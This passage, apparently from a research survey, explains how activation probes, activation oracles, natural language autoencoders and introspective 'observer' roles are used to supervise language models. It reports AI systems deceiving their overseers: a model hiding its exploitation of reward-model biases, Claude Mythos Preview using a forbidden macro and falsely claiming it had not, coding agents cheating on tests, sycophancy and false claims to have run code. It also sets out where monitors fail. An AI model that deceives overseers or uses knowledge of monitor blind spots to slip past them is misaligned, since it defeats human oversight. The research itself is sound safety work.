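In the first example, w·h is 3.2 and w·w is 2.24, so h′ is about (0.29, −0.43, −0.64). Since w·h′ is zero, the probe's score drops from 0.77 to σ(−2), or 0.12. The same subtraction gives every text that score, so the probe no longer distinguishes between texts. The network then continues from h′ instead of h. If the probe detects lies and the network still lies just as often, the network wasn't relying on the direction w.

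Removing a probe's direction may leave the same information elsewhere in the model. Boxo and colleagues repeatedly trained a probe, removed its direction and trained another on what was left. They found 20 directions that carried information about deception in one model and nearly 100 in others. Removing many directions might change behaviour just by damaging the activation, so Elazar and colleagues (2021) compared such removals with the removal of the same number of random directions.

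Experiments of this kind have given different results in different networks. *Emergent Vision-Shaped Thinking in Text-Only Reasoning through Multimodal Training* (2026) describes probes that could read spatial information in two models. In Chameleon-7B, intervening along a single direction had the intended effect. In BAGEL, neither intervening along a single direction nor removing 16 dimensions affected spatial tasks selectively, and removing the dimensions harmed performance on control tasks more than on spatial ones. BAGEL contained the spatial information, but it was mixed with processing that the model needed for other tasks.

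*Decodability is Not Causality* (2026) compares the features that a single probe relies on. The researchers used a sparse autoencoder to split activations into features, then ranked them twice, by importance to the probe and by estimated effect on the model's output. Ablating features that ranked highly on both lists flipped the output much more often than ablating the same number of features that mattered only to the probe. Many of the features the probe relied on seem to have had little effect on the model's decision.

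A probe that finds nothing doesn't prove that a layer is irrelevant. *Causality ≠ Decodability, and Vice Versa* (2025) examines image transformers that count objects. In middle layers, probes could recover little about the count from the activations at the objects' positions, yet replacing those activations changed the model's count. In the final layer, probes recovered the count accurately from the same positions, but replacing the activations had no effect.

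A probe used as an alarm can detect lies by reading a by-product of lying that the network doesn't use, for as long as the by-product accompanies the lies. But a supervisor can't learn from such a probe how the network came to lie, and there is less reason to expect it to keep working in new conditions than a probe that reads information the network uses.

### From a score to an alarm

Probes with an excellent AUROC can make poor alarms. In *AgentDecept* (2026), a probe for detecting AI agents that falsify information had an AUROC of 0.979. With a threshold set for 2% false alarms, it detected 56.8% of the cases, and with one set for 1%, only 18.9%. (The agents in this test ran on Gemini, while the activations came from GLM-4.7-Flash as it processed their transcripts. The probe therefore detected signs of falsification in the record of what the agents did, not inside the network that did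 it.)

Suppose a probe scores 20 of 1,000 harmless texts above every deceptive text and the other 980 below all of them. Its AUROC is 0.98, but any threshold low enough to detect even one deceptive text also flags those 20 harmless ones. A supervisor that can tolerate only ten false alarms would therefore detect none of the deceptive texts.

False alarms are a bigger problem when the event is rare. Suppose that 100 of a million conversations involve a cyberattack, and a probe detects 90% of attacks with a false-alarm rate of 1%. It would flag 90 attacks and 9,999 of the 999,900 harmless conversations. Fewer than one in 100 flagged conversations would involve an attack, so people who reviewed them all would spend nearly all their time on innocent users.

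A second, more expensive check helps because it has to examine only the flagged conversations. Suppose a language model reads these 10,089 and again passes on 90% of the attacks and 1% of the rest:

| | Attacks flagged | Harmless conversations flagged | Share of alarms that are real |
|---|---|---|---|
| Probe alone | 90 | 9,999 | 0.9% |
| Probe, then language model | 81 | 100 | 45% |

The language model reads about 1% of the traffic, and reviewers read 181 conversations instead of 10,089, but nine more attacks go undetected. The calculation also assumes that the two monitors' errors are independent. If the word "emergency" triggered false alarms in both, many of those alarms would survive the second check.

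McKenzie and colleagues found that combining a probe with a weaker language model worked better than using either alone, which is some evidence that the two make different mistakes. They also suggest a looser threshold for the probe, since a false alarm at that stage only uses some computation. At a false-alarm rate of 20%, the second monitor would read about 200,000 of the million conversations.

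Kramár and colleagues use two thresholds on the probe's score. The probe alone decides the clear cases, and Gemini 2.5 Flash reads those that score in between. This combination had a lower error than Flash alone at about a fiftieth of the cost, though the margins of error mostly overlap. For unclear cases, Oldfield and colleagues' probe adds terms to its own calculation, such as products of pairs of numbers in the activation, instead of using a second model.

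### What activations add to the text

A text monitor needs no access to the network's internals, so probing activations is worth the extra effort only if it improves on text monitoring. *Telling FIBS* (2026) reports mixed results from direct comparisons. Probes matched or beat text monitors on several tasks, including detecting models that deliberately gave false answers to unsafe requests. But an automated agent that audits models for misbehaviour did no better with access to internals.

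*From Probe Scores to Alarm Policies* (Gao, 2026) points out that a network computes its activations from the text it has received, using fixed weights. In theory, someone with the whole text, the weights and unlimited computing power could therefore work out anything the activations contain. Activations can only help because real monitors are limited or don't see all of the text.

Gao measured the practical benefit of reading activations by comparing monitors given only the visible history with monitors also given activations. The tasks were detecting high-stakes conversations, predicting whether a model would refuse a request, and predicting whether an agent would obey malicious instructions planted in a tool's output. Gao set each threshold on separate data, aiming to keep false alarms below 5% or 10%.

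| Task | Monitor | AUROC | Detected, 5% limit | Detected, 10% limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| High stakes | Text | 0.940 | 38% | 67% |
| High stakes | Text and activations | 0.957 | 64% | 74% |
| Refusals | Text | 0.899 | 61% | 74% |
| Refusals | Text and activations | 0.935 | 72% | 78% |
| Planted instructions | Text | 0.786 | 5% | 58% |
| Planted instructions | Text and activations | 0.799 | 3% | 58% |

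For high-stakes conversations, the AUROC barely changed, but detection at the stricter limit rose by 26 percentage points. The text monitor for this task used only simple word-based features, so a better one might have closed some of the gap. On the other two tasks, the text monitor also used forecasts from a language model with 14 billion parameters. Activations still improved the results for refusals, but not for planted instructions.

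In the agent task, one monitor that averaged activations over the whole request had an AUROC of 0.922 for individual attempts but detected none of the 38 unsafe cases at the 5% limit. Thresholds meant to allow 10% false alarms produced 19–20% on the test data, because the test cases differed from those used to set the thresholds. The experiment can't show how common such failures are, because it tested only one model, with 7 billion parameters, and had slightly fewer unsafe cases than the 40 Gao had planned for.

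Setting a strict threshold takes many harmless examples. Suppose a developer sets it at the highest score among m independent harmless examples. The true false-alarm rate exceeds 5% only if none of them came from the top 5% of harmless scores, which has a probability of 0.95^m. This probability first falls below 5% at m = 59. In a fourth task, Gao had only 23 independent harmless examples and therefore set no threshold.

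A probe's false-alarm rate also depends on what counts as one case. If a probe runs ten times during an agent's harmless task, each time with a 5% chance of a false alarm, and the errors are independent, the chance of at least one false alarm is 1 − 0.95¹⁰, or about 40%.

The way a probe's threshold is set can change a published result. *Did you lie?* reproduced the performance of an earlier deception probe only by following the released code, which set the threshold from the scores of individual tokens, but the earlier paper had described using one average score per text.

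### Rounding differences

The same probe can give different results on the same network and prompt. Computers round numbers as they add, so the order of addition matters. With three significant digits, 1,000 + 4 rounds to 1,000, and adding another 4 gives 1,000 again. Adding 4 + 4 first and then 1,000 gives 1,010. The order can depend on the *batch size*, the number of requests a server processes together. Servers may also store numbers with different precision.

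In *Same Probe, Different Numbers*, Khatri (2026) trained 768 probes on three models to classify film reviews by sentiment and text messages as spam or not, then varied the batch size and precision. This changed 0.076% of verdicts when the probes read the last token of the prompt and 2.8% when they read the 20th generated token.

Most of that increase came from changes in the text. When two tokens are nearly tied, rounding sometimes changes which one the model picks, and the model then continues with different words. With one common 16-bit format, changing the batch size made the two runs diverge by the 20th token in 25% of cases. Verdicts changed 0.15% of the time where the tokens Khatri checked were the same in both runs, and 12.9% of the time where they differed. With 32-bit numbers, changing the batch size changed no verdicts in 201,960 comparisons.

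Most of this doesn't show up in average accuracy, because changes in opposite directions cancel out. At the 20th token, average accuracy moved by only 0.31 percentage points. A developer checking an old verdict should rerun the saved text, because a new run may produce different words. Khatri expects safety probes to be more sensitive than these, because safety probes often use strict thresholds on cases harder to separate than spam.

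Unlike rounding, training changes the network's weights. Studies that Kumar reviews indicate that training a network against its reader can make the reader unreliable.

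## Models that describe activations in words

An auditor who doesn't know what a model might be hiding can't decide in advance what a probe should detect. The auditor needs a tool that can answer new questions about an activation or describe it without being asked a question. Language models trained to take activations as input can do both. Their answers are easier to use than a probe's score but harder to trust, because a language model can write a plausible sentence about an activation it has failed to decode.

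### Putting an activation into a prompt

An *activation oracle* is a language model trained to answer questions in words about the activations of another model, the target model. For example, an auditor could ask it whether the target model has registered a film review as positive. Karvonen, Chua and colleagues developed the idea from an earlier method, LatentQA, in *Activation Oracles* (2025). They make an oracle by adding a small set of weights to a copy of the target model and training those weights.

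1. The auditor runs the target network on the review and copies the residual stream at one layer, say layer 18, for three of the tokens.
2. The auditor writes a prompt for the oracle. It contains the layer number, three placeholder tokens and the question "Is this a positive sentiment?"
3. While the oracle processes this prompt, a hook after its second layer adds one of the copied activations to the oracle's own vector at each placeholder.
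4. The oracle's remaining layers process the changed vectors, and the oracle writes its answer.

The addition in step 3 follows this formula, where h is the oracle's vector at a placeholder, v is the activation from the target network, and the bars stand for the length of a vector:

h′ = h + |h| · v/|v|

If h = (4, −3), its length is 5. If v = (30, 40), its length is 50 and v/|v| is (0.6, 0.8). Then

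h′ = (4, −3) + 5 × (0.6, 0.8) = (7, 1)

An activation of (0.3, 0.4) would give the same result, because the formula keeps only the direction of v. The oracle can therefore accept vectors from different layers without adjusting for their size, but it loses any information in their size. Karvonen and colleagues add v to h because replacing h made the vectors grow excessively during training.

The oracle learns from about a million examples of three tasks. In roughly 600,000 of them, it receives the activations of 1 to 20 consecutive tokens and predicts the tokens just before or after them. Any text can supply such examples, so nobody has to label them. Another set comes from conversations in which the assistant had hidden instructions, for example to talk like a pirate, and the oracle answers questions such as "What is the assistant's tone?" The rest are yes-or-no questions adapted from seven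 existing datasets, such as whether a statement is true. Training an oracle for a model with 8 billion parameters took only ten hours on one high-end chip.

### Secrets that are not in the text

Karvonen and colleagues tested their oracles on models that withhold information. In one test, twenty versions of Gemma-2-9B had each learned to give hints about its own secret word without saying it. The oracle had been trained only on activations from the original Gemma, but it named the secret word 21% of the time, compared with 4% for the best earlier method that used the model's internals. In another test, a version of Llama-3.3-70B received an encoded instruction in its prompt and followed it without revealing it. The oracle identified the instruction in 59% of cases, compared with 52% for the best earlier internal method.

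The oracle can also read a difference between two activations. The researchers fine-tuned models on a narrow kind of bad advice, ran the original and fine-tuned versions on the same harmless prompt, and subtracted one set of activations from the other. The oracle could use the difference to identify the subject of the bad advice, such as risky investments, about as well as a specialised method that needed tuning for every model.

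The oracle is wrong about the secret word four times out of five, so its answers are leads to check rather than findings. On one of three secret-keeping tasks, it did worse than a simpler method that needs no internal access, in which the researchers had the model continue a user's message that began with words like "The secret is". When the oracle does name the secret word, it can't have found it by reconstructing the text the target network processed, because the word appears nowhere in that text. Many other tests of models that describe activations don't rule out this explanation.

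### What a reader can answer without the activations

Li, Ceballos Arroyo and colleagues (2026), in *Do Activation Verbalization Methods Convey Privileged Information?*, ran a common test of activation readers with and without the activations. In the test, a target network processes a short text about a country, such as the United States, and the reader has to name the country's currency. For comparison, they gave an ordinary copy of the same model only the text and the question. They tested LatentQA and Patchscopes, which inserts an activation into a model with no special training. The table shows average accuracy over six categories of facts.

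| What the reader receives | Llama 3.1 8B | Ministral 8B |
|---|---|---|
| Activations, read with LatentQA | 0.64 | 0.61 |
| An activation, read with Patchscopes | 0.38 | 0.27 |
| The text alone | 0.64 | 0.68 |

LatentQA scored 0.64, but a model without access to the network's internals scored the same, so the result doesn't show that LatentQA can read those internals. It may have used the activations only to recover the text. To test this, Li and colleagues trained another model to reconstruct the text from the activations, then gave the reconstructions to an ordinary Llama, which also averaged 0.64. They call recovering the text this way *inversion*, and it adds nothing for a supervisor that already has the transcript. Such a supervisor needs *privileged access*, meaning information available from a model's internals or weights but not from its visible text.

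A stricter check holds the nearby text constant. Researchers gave an oracle for Qwen3-32B the activations of neutral phrases such as "That means we only need to". Each phrase occurred in two solutions, one to a complete maths problem and one to a version with a missing measurement. The oracle gave the same answer for both in 53 of 54 cases and never correctly reported that information was missing. These activations may not have contained the difference, but the oracle didn't report that it was unable to distinguish the two. It often reported that information was missing when the problem was complete.

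A correct answer may also come from the reader's own knowledge. Li and colleagues trained a target network on biographies of invented people and gave the reader activations from prompts about them. When the details fitted the names, such as a Spanish name paired with a Spanish-speaking country, LatentQA gave the right country 72% of the time. Its accuracy fell to 3% when the researchers shuffled the details among the people and to zero when they made the details up, which showed that the reader had been inferring the country from the name. In the reverse experiment, they trained only the reader on the made-up details. The target network's activations could not have contained those details, but LatentQA still gave the "right" answer in 12–45% of cases, depending on the detail. Lucky guesses may explain part of this, since each kind of detail had few possible values.

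Karvonen and colleagues ran their own version of the shuffled test. Their training raised accuracy from about 5% to 14% on open-weight models, and an oracle for Claude Haiku 3.5 reached 35%. So wider training does help an oracle report information held in the target network. But when the researchers asked the open-weight models directly, they answered more than 80% of the same kind of question.

Li and colleagues found that a reader from a different model family performed very poorly, although its different background knowledge could make its guesses easier to spot. When they trained Ministral to read Llama's activations, its average accuracy was 0.08, compared with 0.64 when Llama read its own. A supervisor therefore usually needs a reader built from the target network or a closely related model, but that reader is also the most likely to be able to answer without using the activations.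 The secret-word game avoids this problem because the oracle comes from a version of the model that never learned the secret.

### When to believe an oracle

Karvonen and colleagues warn that their oracles often give an answer even when they have little information. An auditor would like a confidence score with each answer, and the obvious way to get one is to ask the oracle. In *Confidence and Calibration of Activation Oracles*, Torrielli, Schneider-Kamp and Galke Poech (2026) compared asking with four other methods on the secret-word game. They used four oracles with 8 to 27 billion parameters and 6,000 answers for each method. The prompts for the 20 words differed only in their activations, so without activations no method could be right more than 5% of the time.

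The AUROC here measures how well the confidence scores separate correct answers from wrong ones. The ranges cover the four oracles.

| How the auditor gets the confidence score | Accuracy | AUROC |
|---|---|---|
| Ask the oracle for a number from 0 to 100 | 22–43% | 0.40–0.53 |
| Ask the question 20 times and count how often the most common answer appears | 22–43% | 0.72–0.89 |
| Have the oracle score each of the 20 possible words | 53–65% | 0.92–0.96 |

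The confidence score that an oracle writes does not reliably show whether its answer is correct. One oracle wrote "100" almost every time. Another gave 100% confidence to both a correct and a wrong answer about a model hiding the word "blue". When Torrielli and colleagues repeated the questions, the correct answer came up in 15 of 20 attempts and the wrong one in 2.

Scoring the possible words also makes the oracle more accurate. When it answered freely and got the word wrong, it almost never named one of the other 19 secrets, but wrote something like "secret" or "password", often copied from the question. Scoring ruled out those answers, and the oracle then picked the right word in a third to a half of the same cases, so it had more information about the secret than its written answers showed.

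An auditor looking for an unknown goal has no list of 20 candidates, so asking the same question repeatedly is more realistic. In *Building Better Activation Oracles*, Bauer, De Schamphelaere and colleagues (2026) tested this on the same game. About 47% of the oracle's unfiltered answers were correct. When the researchers kept only answers on which at least 80% of ten attempts agreed, accuracy rose to 94%, but only 19% of the questions still had an answer. For every 1,000 questions, the filter would reduce wrong answers from 534 to about 11 and correct answers from 466 to about 183. It is therefore more useful to an auditor who has to act on each answer than to one who only wants leads.

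Agreement measures how consistently the oracle answers, and an oracle can be consistently wrong. Bersia and Gaintseva (2026), in *When Activation Oracles Learn Not to Read*, found a way to produce such an error by accident. They fine-tuned versions of Qwen3-8B to keep one of five words secret: leaf, moon, wave, flag or book. They then trained a separate oracle on the activations of each version. One would expect the oracle trained on the "leaf" model to be the best at finding "leaf". Among models trained purely to give hints, the opposite happened:

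| Activations the oracle was trained on | Secret word found |
|---|---|
| The original model's | 94% |
| Those of a model with a different secret | 71% |
| Those of the model with the same secret | 35% |

The oracle's decline was selective. Given a model that was hiding both "leaf" and "moon", the "leaf" oracle assigned a low probability to "leaf" and a much higher one to "moon", and the "moon" oracle did the reverse. A probe could still detect the missing word in the oracle's own late layers, so the oracle was receiving the word but not reporting it. When Bersia and Gaintseva removed the oracle's added weights from layers 18 to 23, the probability of the right word recovered more than when they removed those of any other layers.

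A likely explanation is that all the training activations contained traces of the word that were unrelated to the answers, so the oracle learned to ignore them. The study doesn't test this directly. It also covers one small model and five words, and the differences were smaller for models trained to refuse any request for the secret. Still, the result complicates the usual advice to refit a reader after every update. A developer that retrains an oracle on a new version of a model should keep the old oracle and compare the two oracles' answers, because the new one may have learned to ignore what changed.

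### Better questions in training

An oracle's answers can also be too vague to be right or wrong. Torrielli and colleagues cite a test on safety tasks in which about half of an oracle's free-text answers were too generic to check. Bauer and colleagues traced part of the problem to the training questions about hidden instructions. The answers to these questions are often hard to recover from the activations, so an oracle trained on them may learn to guess or to stay general.

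They replaced these questions with new ones written by a language model. The model split a chain of thought from the target network in two and wrote a question about the second part. It chose questions that would be hard to answer from the words of the first part but might be answerable from the activations at that point. The oracle then learned to answer them from those activations. The researchers also gave the oracle activations from five neighbouring layers at a time, took more of the training text from the target network's own output, and doubled the strength of the added activations.

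To measure the effect, Bauer and colleagues built AObench, a set of tests designed to be hard to pass by reconstructing the text. Guessing scores 0, the original recipe scored 0.244, and the full new recipe scored 0.435. The new questions alone raised the score to 0.310, about a third of the total gain. The score for how specific the answers were rose from 0.076 to 0.205. They call the gains marginal in capability but substantial in ease of use, and say that the improved oracle still frequently invents details.

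They also found that some earlier tests had underrated oracles. On one task, the oracle had to say whether a user's opinion had swayed a model's reasoning. It answered "No" nearly every time, so its accuracy was 50%. But the probability it gave to "Yes" was usually higher when "Yes" was correct (AUROC 0.83). A probe would provide the same information, and when Bauer and colleagues trained oracles on narrow tasks, the oracles did no better than simple linear probes. Oracles are more useful for open questions, such as why a model abandoned a line of reasoning.

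### From an activation to text and back

Training an oracle requires questions with known answers, which nobody has for most of what an activation contains. A *natural language autoencoder* (NLA) avoids this requirement. It consists of two models, a *verbaliser* that turns an activation into text and a *reconstructor* that tries to rebuild the activation from the text alone. If the rebuilt activation is close to the original, the text must have carried much of its information. Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026) developed the method at Anthropic, used it on the company's Claude models, and described it in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*.

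Both models start as copies of the target network, and the reconstructor keeps only the layers up to the one that supplies the activations. The *reconstruction loss* is the squared distance between the original activation and the rebuilt one. Suppose the activation is (0.6, 0.8) and the verbaliser writes two descriptions:

| Description | Rebuilt activation | Loss |
|---|---|---|
| A sentence about France that needs the name of a city | (0.5, 0.9) | 0.1² + 0.1² = 0.02 |
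| A question about cooking | (0.9, 0.1) | 0.3² + 0.7² = 0.58 |

The two models train at the same time. The reconstructor can learn directly from the gradient of the loss. The verbaliser outputs separate words, so it needs *reinforcement learning*, in which a model produces several outputs and training makes the ones with higher rewards more likely. The reward is higher when the loss is lower, so the verbaliser becomes more likely to write descriptions like the one about France.

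The overall measure is the fraction of variance explained:

fraction explained = 1 − (average loss ÷ average loss from always guessing the mean activation)

If the average loss is 0.15 and guessing the mean gives a loss of 0.5, the fraction is 1 − 0.15/0.5 = 0.7. A perfect NLA would score 1.

This objective does not require the text to be true or even readable. Some early runs drifted into garbled text while the reconstructions kept improving. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues therefore begin with ordinary supervised training. Claude Opus 4.5 reads snippets of text and writes short summaries of what a language model would need to consider at that point. The verbaliser learns to produce these summaries from the activations, and the reconstructor learns the reverse. Supervised training gives a fraction of 0.3 to 0.4, and reinforcement learning raises it to between 0.6 and 0.8. But the supervised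 training also teaches the verbaliser to write in the style of Claude's guesses about a model's thoughts, so the fact that a description sounds like a report of inner reasoning is not evidence that it is one. The researchers acknowledge that the summaries introduce unknown biases.

They also tested whether the two models had developed a private code, with the reconstructor relying on odd word choices instead of meaning. If so, rewording a description would ruin the reconstruction. Paraphrasing the descriptions, shuffling their points or translating them into French lowered the score only slightly.

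The reconstructor also allows descriptions to be tested by editing them and using the result to change the network. Claude Opus 4.6 was completing a rhyming couplet whose first line ended with "grab it". The description of its activation at the end of that line, before it had written any of the second, already mentioned "rabbit". The researchers replaced the rabbit with a mouse throughout the description, used the reconstructor to convert both versions into activations, and added the difference to the model's own activation. When they added enough of it, the model stopped ending the poem with "rabbit", and about half of the attempts produced a rhyme such as "mouse" or "house". The description had therefore captured something that affected the model's choice of rhyme, though the success rate suggests that it was incomplete.

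Descriptions can also point researchers to an explanation they had not thought to test. An early version of Opus 4.6 sometimes answered English prompts in Russian. In one case, the descriptions mentioned Russian long before the answer began, and even before the prompt mentioned vodka, the only obvious cue. This led the researchers to look for and find training examples in which the prompt had been translated into English but the answer had been left in its original language.

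### Which claims to believe

A reader *confabulates* when it makes a fluent statement that the activations do not support, and NLAs do this often. In the poem example, the description quoted the phrase "Wearing my white jacket", which appears nowhere in the prompt. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues studied such errors by having another model extract a description's claims about the input text and compare them with the text.

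Claims about the general theme were right more often than claims about specific details. For a passage on Korean history, a description might correctly give the topic as the records of the Joseon dynasty but include the name of a chronicle that doesn't appear in the passage. Most false claims were still related to the subject. An auditor can therefore put some trust in the general theme of a description, but very little in an exact title or quotation.

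The researchers ran the NLA on each of the last ten tokens of a text and counted how many of the earlier descriptions contained each claim from the final one. Claims that recurred were more likely to be true. This makes sense if the verbaliser takes the theme of each description from the activation and fills in the details at random. Checking for repetition would not reveal a bias in the verbaliser, which could produce the same false claim at all ten tokens.

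The reconstructor provides a weaker check on a description's claims. Deleting a true claim usually harmed the reconstruction more than deleting a false one, but the difference was too noisy to show whether a particular claim was true. The share of false claims also stayed roughly constant during training while the reconstructions improved, so a high fraction of variance explained doesn't show that a description is accurate.

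All these results concern claims about the input text, which anyone with the transcript can verify. The claims that matter most to a supervisor are about the model's own processing, such as "the model is planning to mislead the user", and the same checks may not carry over to them. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues use the descriptions to generate hypotheses, which they confirm by other means. For example, they did this when descriptions suggested why Opus 4.6 had misreported a calculation tool's result.

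### Signs that a model recognises a test

Safety tests are less informative if a model recognises them and behaves better than it otherwise would. Models sometimes write that a scenario looks like a test, but they may also recognise a test without writing so. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues looked for such cases in Opus 4.6. From each transcript, they took 50 random tokens of the model's response, generated a description for each, and had another model judge whether the description referred to a test. They counted a transcript as positive if at least one of its 50 descriptions referred to a test. Two of the researchers judged 186 descriptions by hand and agreed with the judging model on 97%.

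The positive rate was above 5% on 10 of 16 evaluations. On seven of those 10, the model never mentioned a test in its text. Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026), a summary of the research, gives a rate of 16% for a test of whether the model takes destructive actions while coding, and 26% for SWE-bench Verified, a set of programming problems. The rate was below 1% for claude.ai conversations whose users had agreed to the use of their data.

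The comparison with real conversations is essential because any of the 50 descriptions of a transcript can trigger a false positive. If errors were independent, wrongly flagging even one description in 1,000 would flag about 5% of all transcripts. The method flagged two of 50 transcripts from Anthropic's internal coding work, and both were conversations about designing evaluations.

The rates could still reflect the text instead of the model's view of it. Programming problems from SWE-bench have a recognisable format, and a verbaliser that is a copy of Claude might recognise that format from the activation and add the word "evaluation" on its own. In one further test of their measure, the researchers rewrote the prompts of eleven evaluations to look more realistic, for example by turning a chemistry exam question into a message from someone in a laboratory. The positive rate fell or stayed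 the same on all eleven, though several of the differences were within the margin of error. In another test, they added a direction associated with being tested to the model's activations, or subtracted it. Adding it raised the rate on all six evaluations, and subtracting it lowered the rate.

The second experiment shows that the verbaliser responds to that direction in the activations, but not that the same direction caused the mentions of tests in unaltered runs. Still, together with the low rate in real conversations, the results are reasonable evidence that the descriptions track something in the model that doesn't appear in its text.

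The measure also misses cases. On a test that gives the model an opportunity to blackmail an engineer, Opus 4.6 wrote that it suspected a test more often than the descriptions indicated. The suspicion took up a small part of a long response, so a sample of 50 random tokens often missed it. Even the descriptions of tokens right next to it didn't mention a test. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues therefore recommend using the rates to compare evaluations, not to estimate how often the model recognises a test.

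### Looking for a hidden motive

The most demanding test of NLAs was an audit of a model with a known flaw. Anthropic had trained a version of Claude Haiku 3.5 on documents about an invented Oxford study, which listed 52 supposed biases of the *reward models* that score answers during training. Further training taught the model to exploit 47 of these biases, for example by adding chocolate to recipes, and to hide this. An AI agent based on Claude Sonnet 4.6 then questioned the model and had to find the motive behind its odd habits.

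Without access to the training data, an agent with an NLA found the motive in 12–15% of its attempts, according to Anthropic. Agents without one succeeded less than 3% of the time, even with other tools for reading internals. In a typical success, the agent got the model to add chocolate to a recipe, ran the NLA on the response, and found descriptions that mentioned known biases of reward models. The NLA mainly helped agents see what the model's odd habits had in common, and didn't significantly increase the number of habits they found.

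Here too, a description may reflect the verbaliser's own knowledge rather than the activation. The verbaliser started as a copy of the flawed model, so it had the invented study in its own weights. It may have mentioned reward models because it associated the recipe with the study, not because the activation contained that idea. But when the researchers trained an NLA on a layer two-thirds of the way through the network instead of one just before the middle, its descriptions no longer mentioned reward models, even though this verbaliser had the same background knowledge. This suggests that the activations do matter. An auditor who only wants to know what the model has learned could use information from either source, but a supervisor who wants to know why the model gave a particular answer needs information from the activation.

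Starting from the flawed model also risks the kind of blind spot that Bersia and Gaintseva found in oracles. This didn't prevent detection here, since mentions of the hidden motive generally became more frequent as the NLA trained. But at least 85% of audits still produced no answer, and an auditor who finds nothing can't tell whether the model is harmless or the reading failed. The choice of layer makes this worse, because someone auditing an unfamiliar model wouldn't know in advance to look in the middle.

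### A cheaper monitor for the descriptions

An NLA writes about 500 tokens for each activation it describes. Describing every token of a 2,000-token transcript would therefore take about a million tokens, and the researchers consider it impractical to cover transcripts of more than about 10,000 tokens in full. Training also takes a lot of compute. For Gemma 3 with 27 billion parameters, the reinforcement learning alone took a day and a half on 16 high-end chips. Live supervision would have to sample only a few positions and use a reader that needs little compute.

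Descriptions suit supervision because they are ordinary text, so a small model that could do nothing with the target network's activations can still search the descriptions for signs of trouble. In one training transcript, for example, Claude Mythos Preview, another Anthropic model, was instructed not to use macros (stored sequences of commands). It used one anyway and added a line to its program stating that it had not. Its visible text gave no reason, but the descriptions of its activations referred to misleading whoever graded the task.

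Researchers tested a version of this arrangement in 2026 on transcripts of coding agents, some of which had cheated to pass their tasks. A monitor with 7 to 27 billion parameters read each transcript, an NLA described the monitor's activations, and a third model, much cheaper to run, decided from the descriptions alone whether the agent had cheated. The researchers wanted to find out whether the monitor had detected cheating that it failed to report in its verdict.

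When given descriptions from eight evenly spaced positions, a language model with 0.5 billion parameters did little better than chance. The descriptions were mostly about the text at each position, such as a list of commands, and looked nearly the same for honest and dishonest solutions. A simple classifier trained on the words in the descriptions did better, and on one of the three collections of transcripts it detected more cheating than the monitor's own verdict did.

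The results improved when the researchers chose the position more carefully. They asked the monitor whether the agent had cheated and took the description at the token where the monitor was about to answer. The monitor had evidently represented some of the cheating it didn't report, because the trained classifier used these descriptions to outperform the monitor's stated answer on most of the data, including transcripts with the agent's own commentary removed.

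Two methods that took less compute did better still. A probe on the same activations was the most accurate method overall, and a classifier that read the monitor's chain of thought generally caught more cheating than one that read the descriptions. The descriptions revealed some cases that the chain of thought missed, so they could supplement the other methods. These results concern how the monitor interpreted a transcript. The agents that cheated were different models, and nobody in this experiment read their activations.

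## A supervisor inside the same network

A supervisor inside the target network doesn't need activations copied out for it, as an activation oracle does. When someone asks an AI assistant about its last answer, the model's attention heads can draw on the vectors it computed at every earlier position, including those that produced that answer. The simplest such supervisor is the assistant itself, but its answers about its own conduct are unreliable. One likely reason is that ordinary training rewards accurate statements about the world, not about the model.

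*Training Language Models for Introspective Oversight* (2026) proposes *introspective oversight*, which adds a separate role, the *observer*, to the same model as the assistant and trains the observer to answer questions about the assistant.

### The observer role

A chat model processes a conversation as a series of turns, each with a label such as "user" or "assistant". The researchers added one label for questions about the assistant and another for the observer's answers. Suppose the assistant claims to have timed two programs, although it cannot run code. If the user asks whether it really did, the assistant may repeat the claim. A supervisor can ask the observer instead. These exchanges stay out of the assistant's context, so they don't affect the rest of the conversation.

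The supervisor can ask for a prediction before the assistant responds or, afterwards, for an account of what the assistant did. In both cases, attention limits what the supervisor can read. Each of its layers receives information from earlier positions only at the same depth, so the supervisor's tenth layer cannot use anything the assistant computed in its sixtieth. The assistant has the same access when a user questions it directly, so any advantage the supervisor has over the assistant must come from the supervisor's training.

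### Two stages of training

In the supervised stage, the observer learned from about 50,000 questions and answers that another model, Claude Haiku 4.5, had written. Half asked for predictions about the assistant's response, such as the phrase it would begin with. For these, the researchers sampled five responses to each prompt and told Haiku to write answers that fitted at least four of them. The other half concerned hidden traits. An instruction made the assistant behave in a certain way, such as sounding like a disappointed museum educator, and the observer had to answer questions about the response without seeing the instruction.

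The reinforcement-learning stage trained the observer to reason before it answered. In one task, it had to pick out a property of the assistant's likely response from options based on the responses of other models. In another, it predicted how an edit to the prompt would change the assistant's behaviour. For example, the assistant treated a short message in Spanish as a greeting in 3 of 10 responses, and the observer had to predict the rate after the removal of a paragraph about internet access. The reward was

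reward = 1 − (predicted rate − actual rate)²

The actual rate was 0.2, so a prediction of 0.3 would earn 0.99 and a prediction of 0.9 would earn 0.51. (The researchers also moved the target rates slightly away from 0 and 1.)

Because the observer and the assistant share weights, training the observer can also change the assistant. To limit this, the researchers alternated both stages with *on-policy distillation*, in which the model writes responses as the assistant and is trained to bring its probabilities for each token closer to the original model's. This mostly preserved the assistant's abilities. Without reasoning, its score fell from 66.8% to 64.1% on MMLU-Pro, a broad test of knowledge, and rose from 77.3% to 82.8% on a set of graduate-level science questions.

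The assistant's behaviour still drifted, and its responses became shorter. When the researchers sampled new responses to 120 training prompts, only 70% of the prediction answers and 34% of the hidden-trait answers still applied. The 34% probably exaggerates the drift, because each hidden-trait answer described one particular response, and some would not have fitted a second response even from the unchanged assistant.

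### Results on Qwen3.6-27B

The researchers tested the observer on five kinds of misconduct that its training had not covered:

- Sycophancy, where a user's stated opinion changes the assistant's moral judgment (1,500 cases).
- Lies under pressure, where the assistant changes its answer to a science question because the user mentions a harmful purpose (146 cases).
- Reward hacking in programming tasks (40 cases).
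- False claims to be human or to have run code (400 cases).
- Value leakage, where a numerical estimate shifts because, for example, a donation to a good cause depends on it (262 cases).

| Supervisor | Mean AUROC |
|---|---|
| Observer | 0.907 |
| Assistant with the same kind of training but no separate role | 0.877 |
| Assistant after honesty training | 0.864 |
| Outside model reading the transcript (GLM-5.3) | 0.828 |
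| Activation oracle | 0.796 |
| Original assistant, asked directly | 0.776 |
| Inkling-Small, an outside model trained on the observer's data | 0.684 |
| Nemotron 3 Super, an outside model trained on the observer's data | 0.647 |

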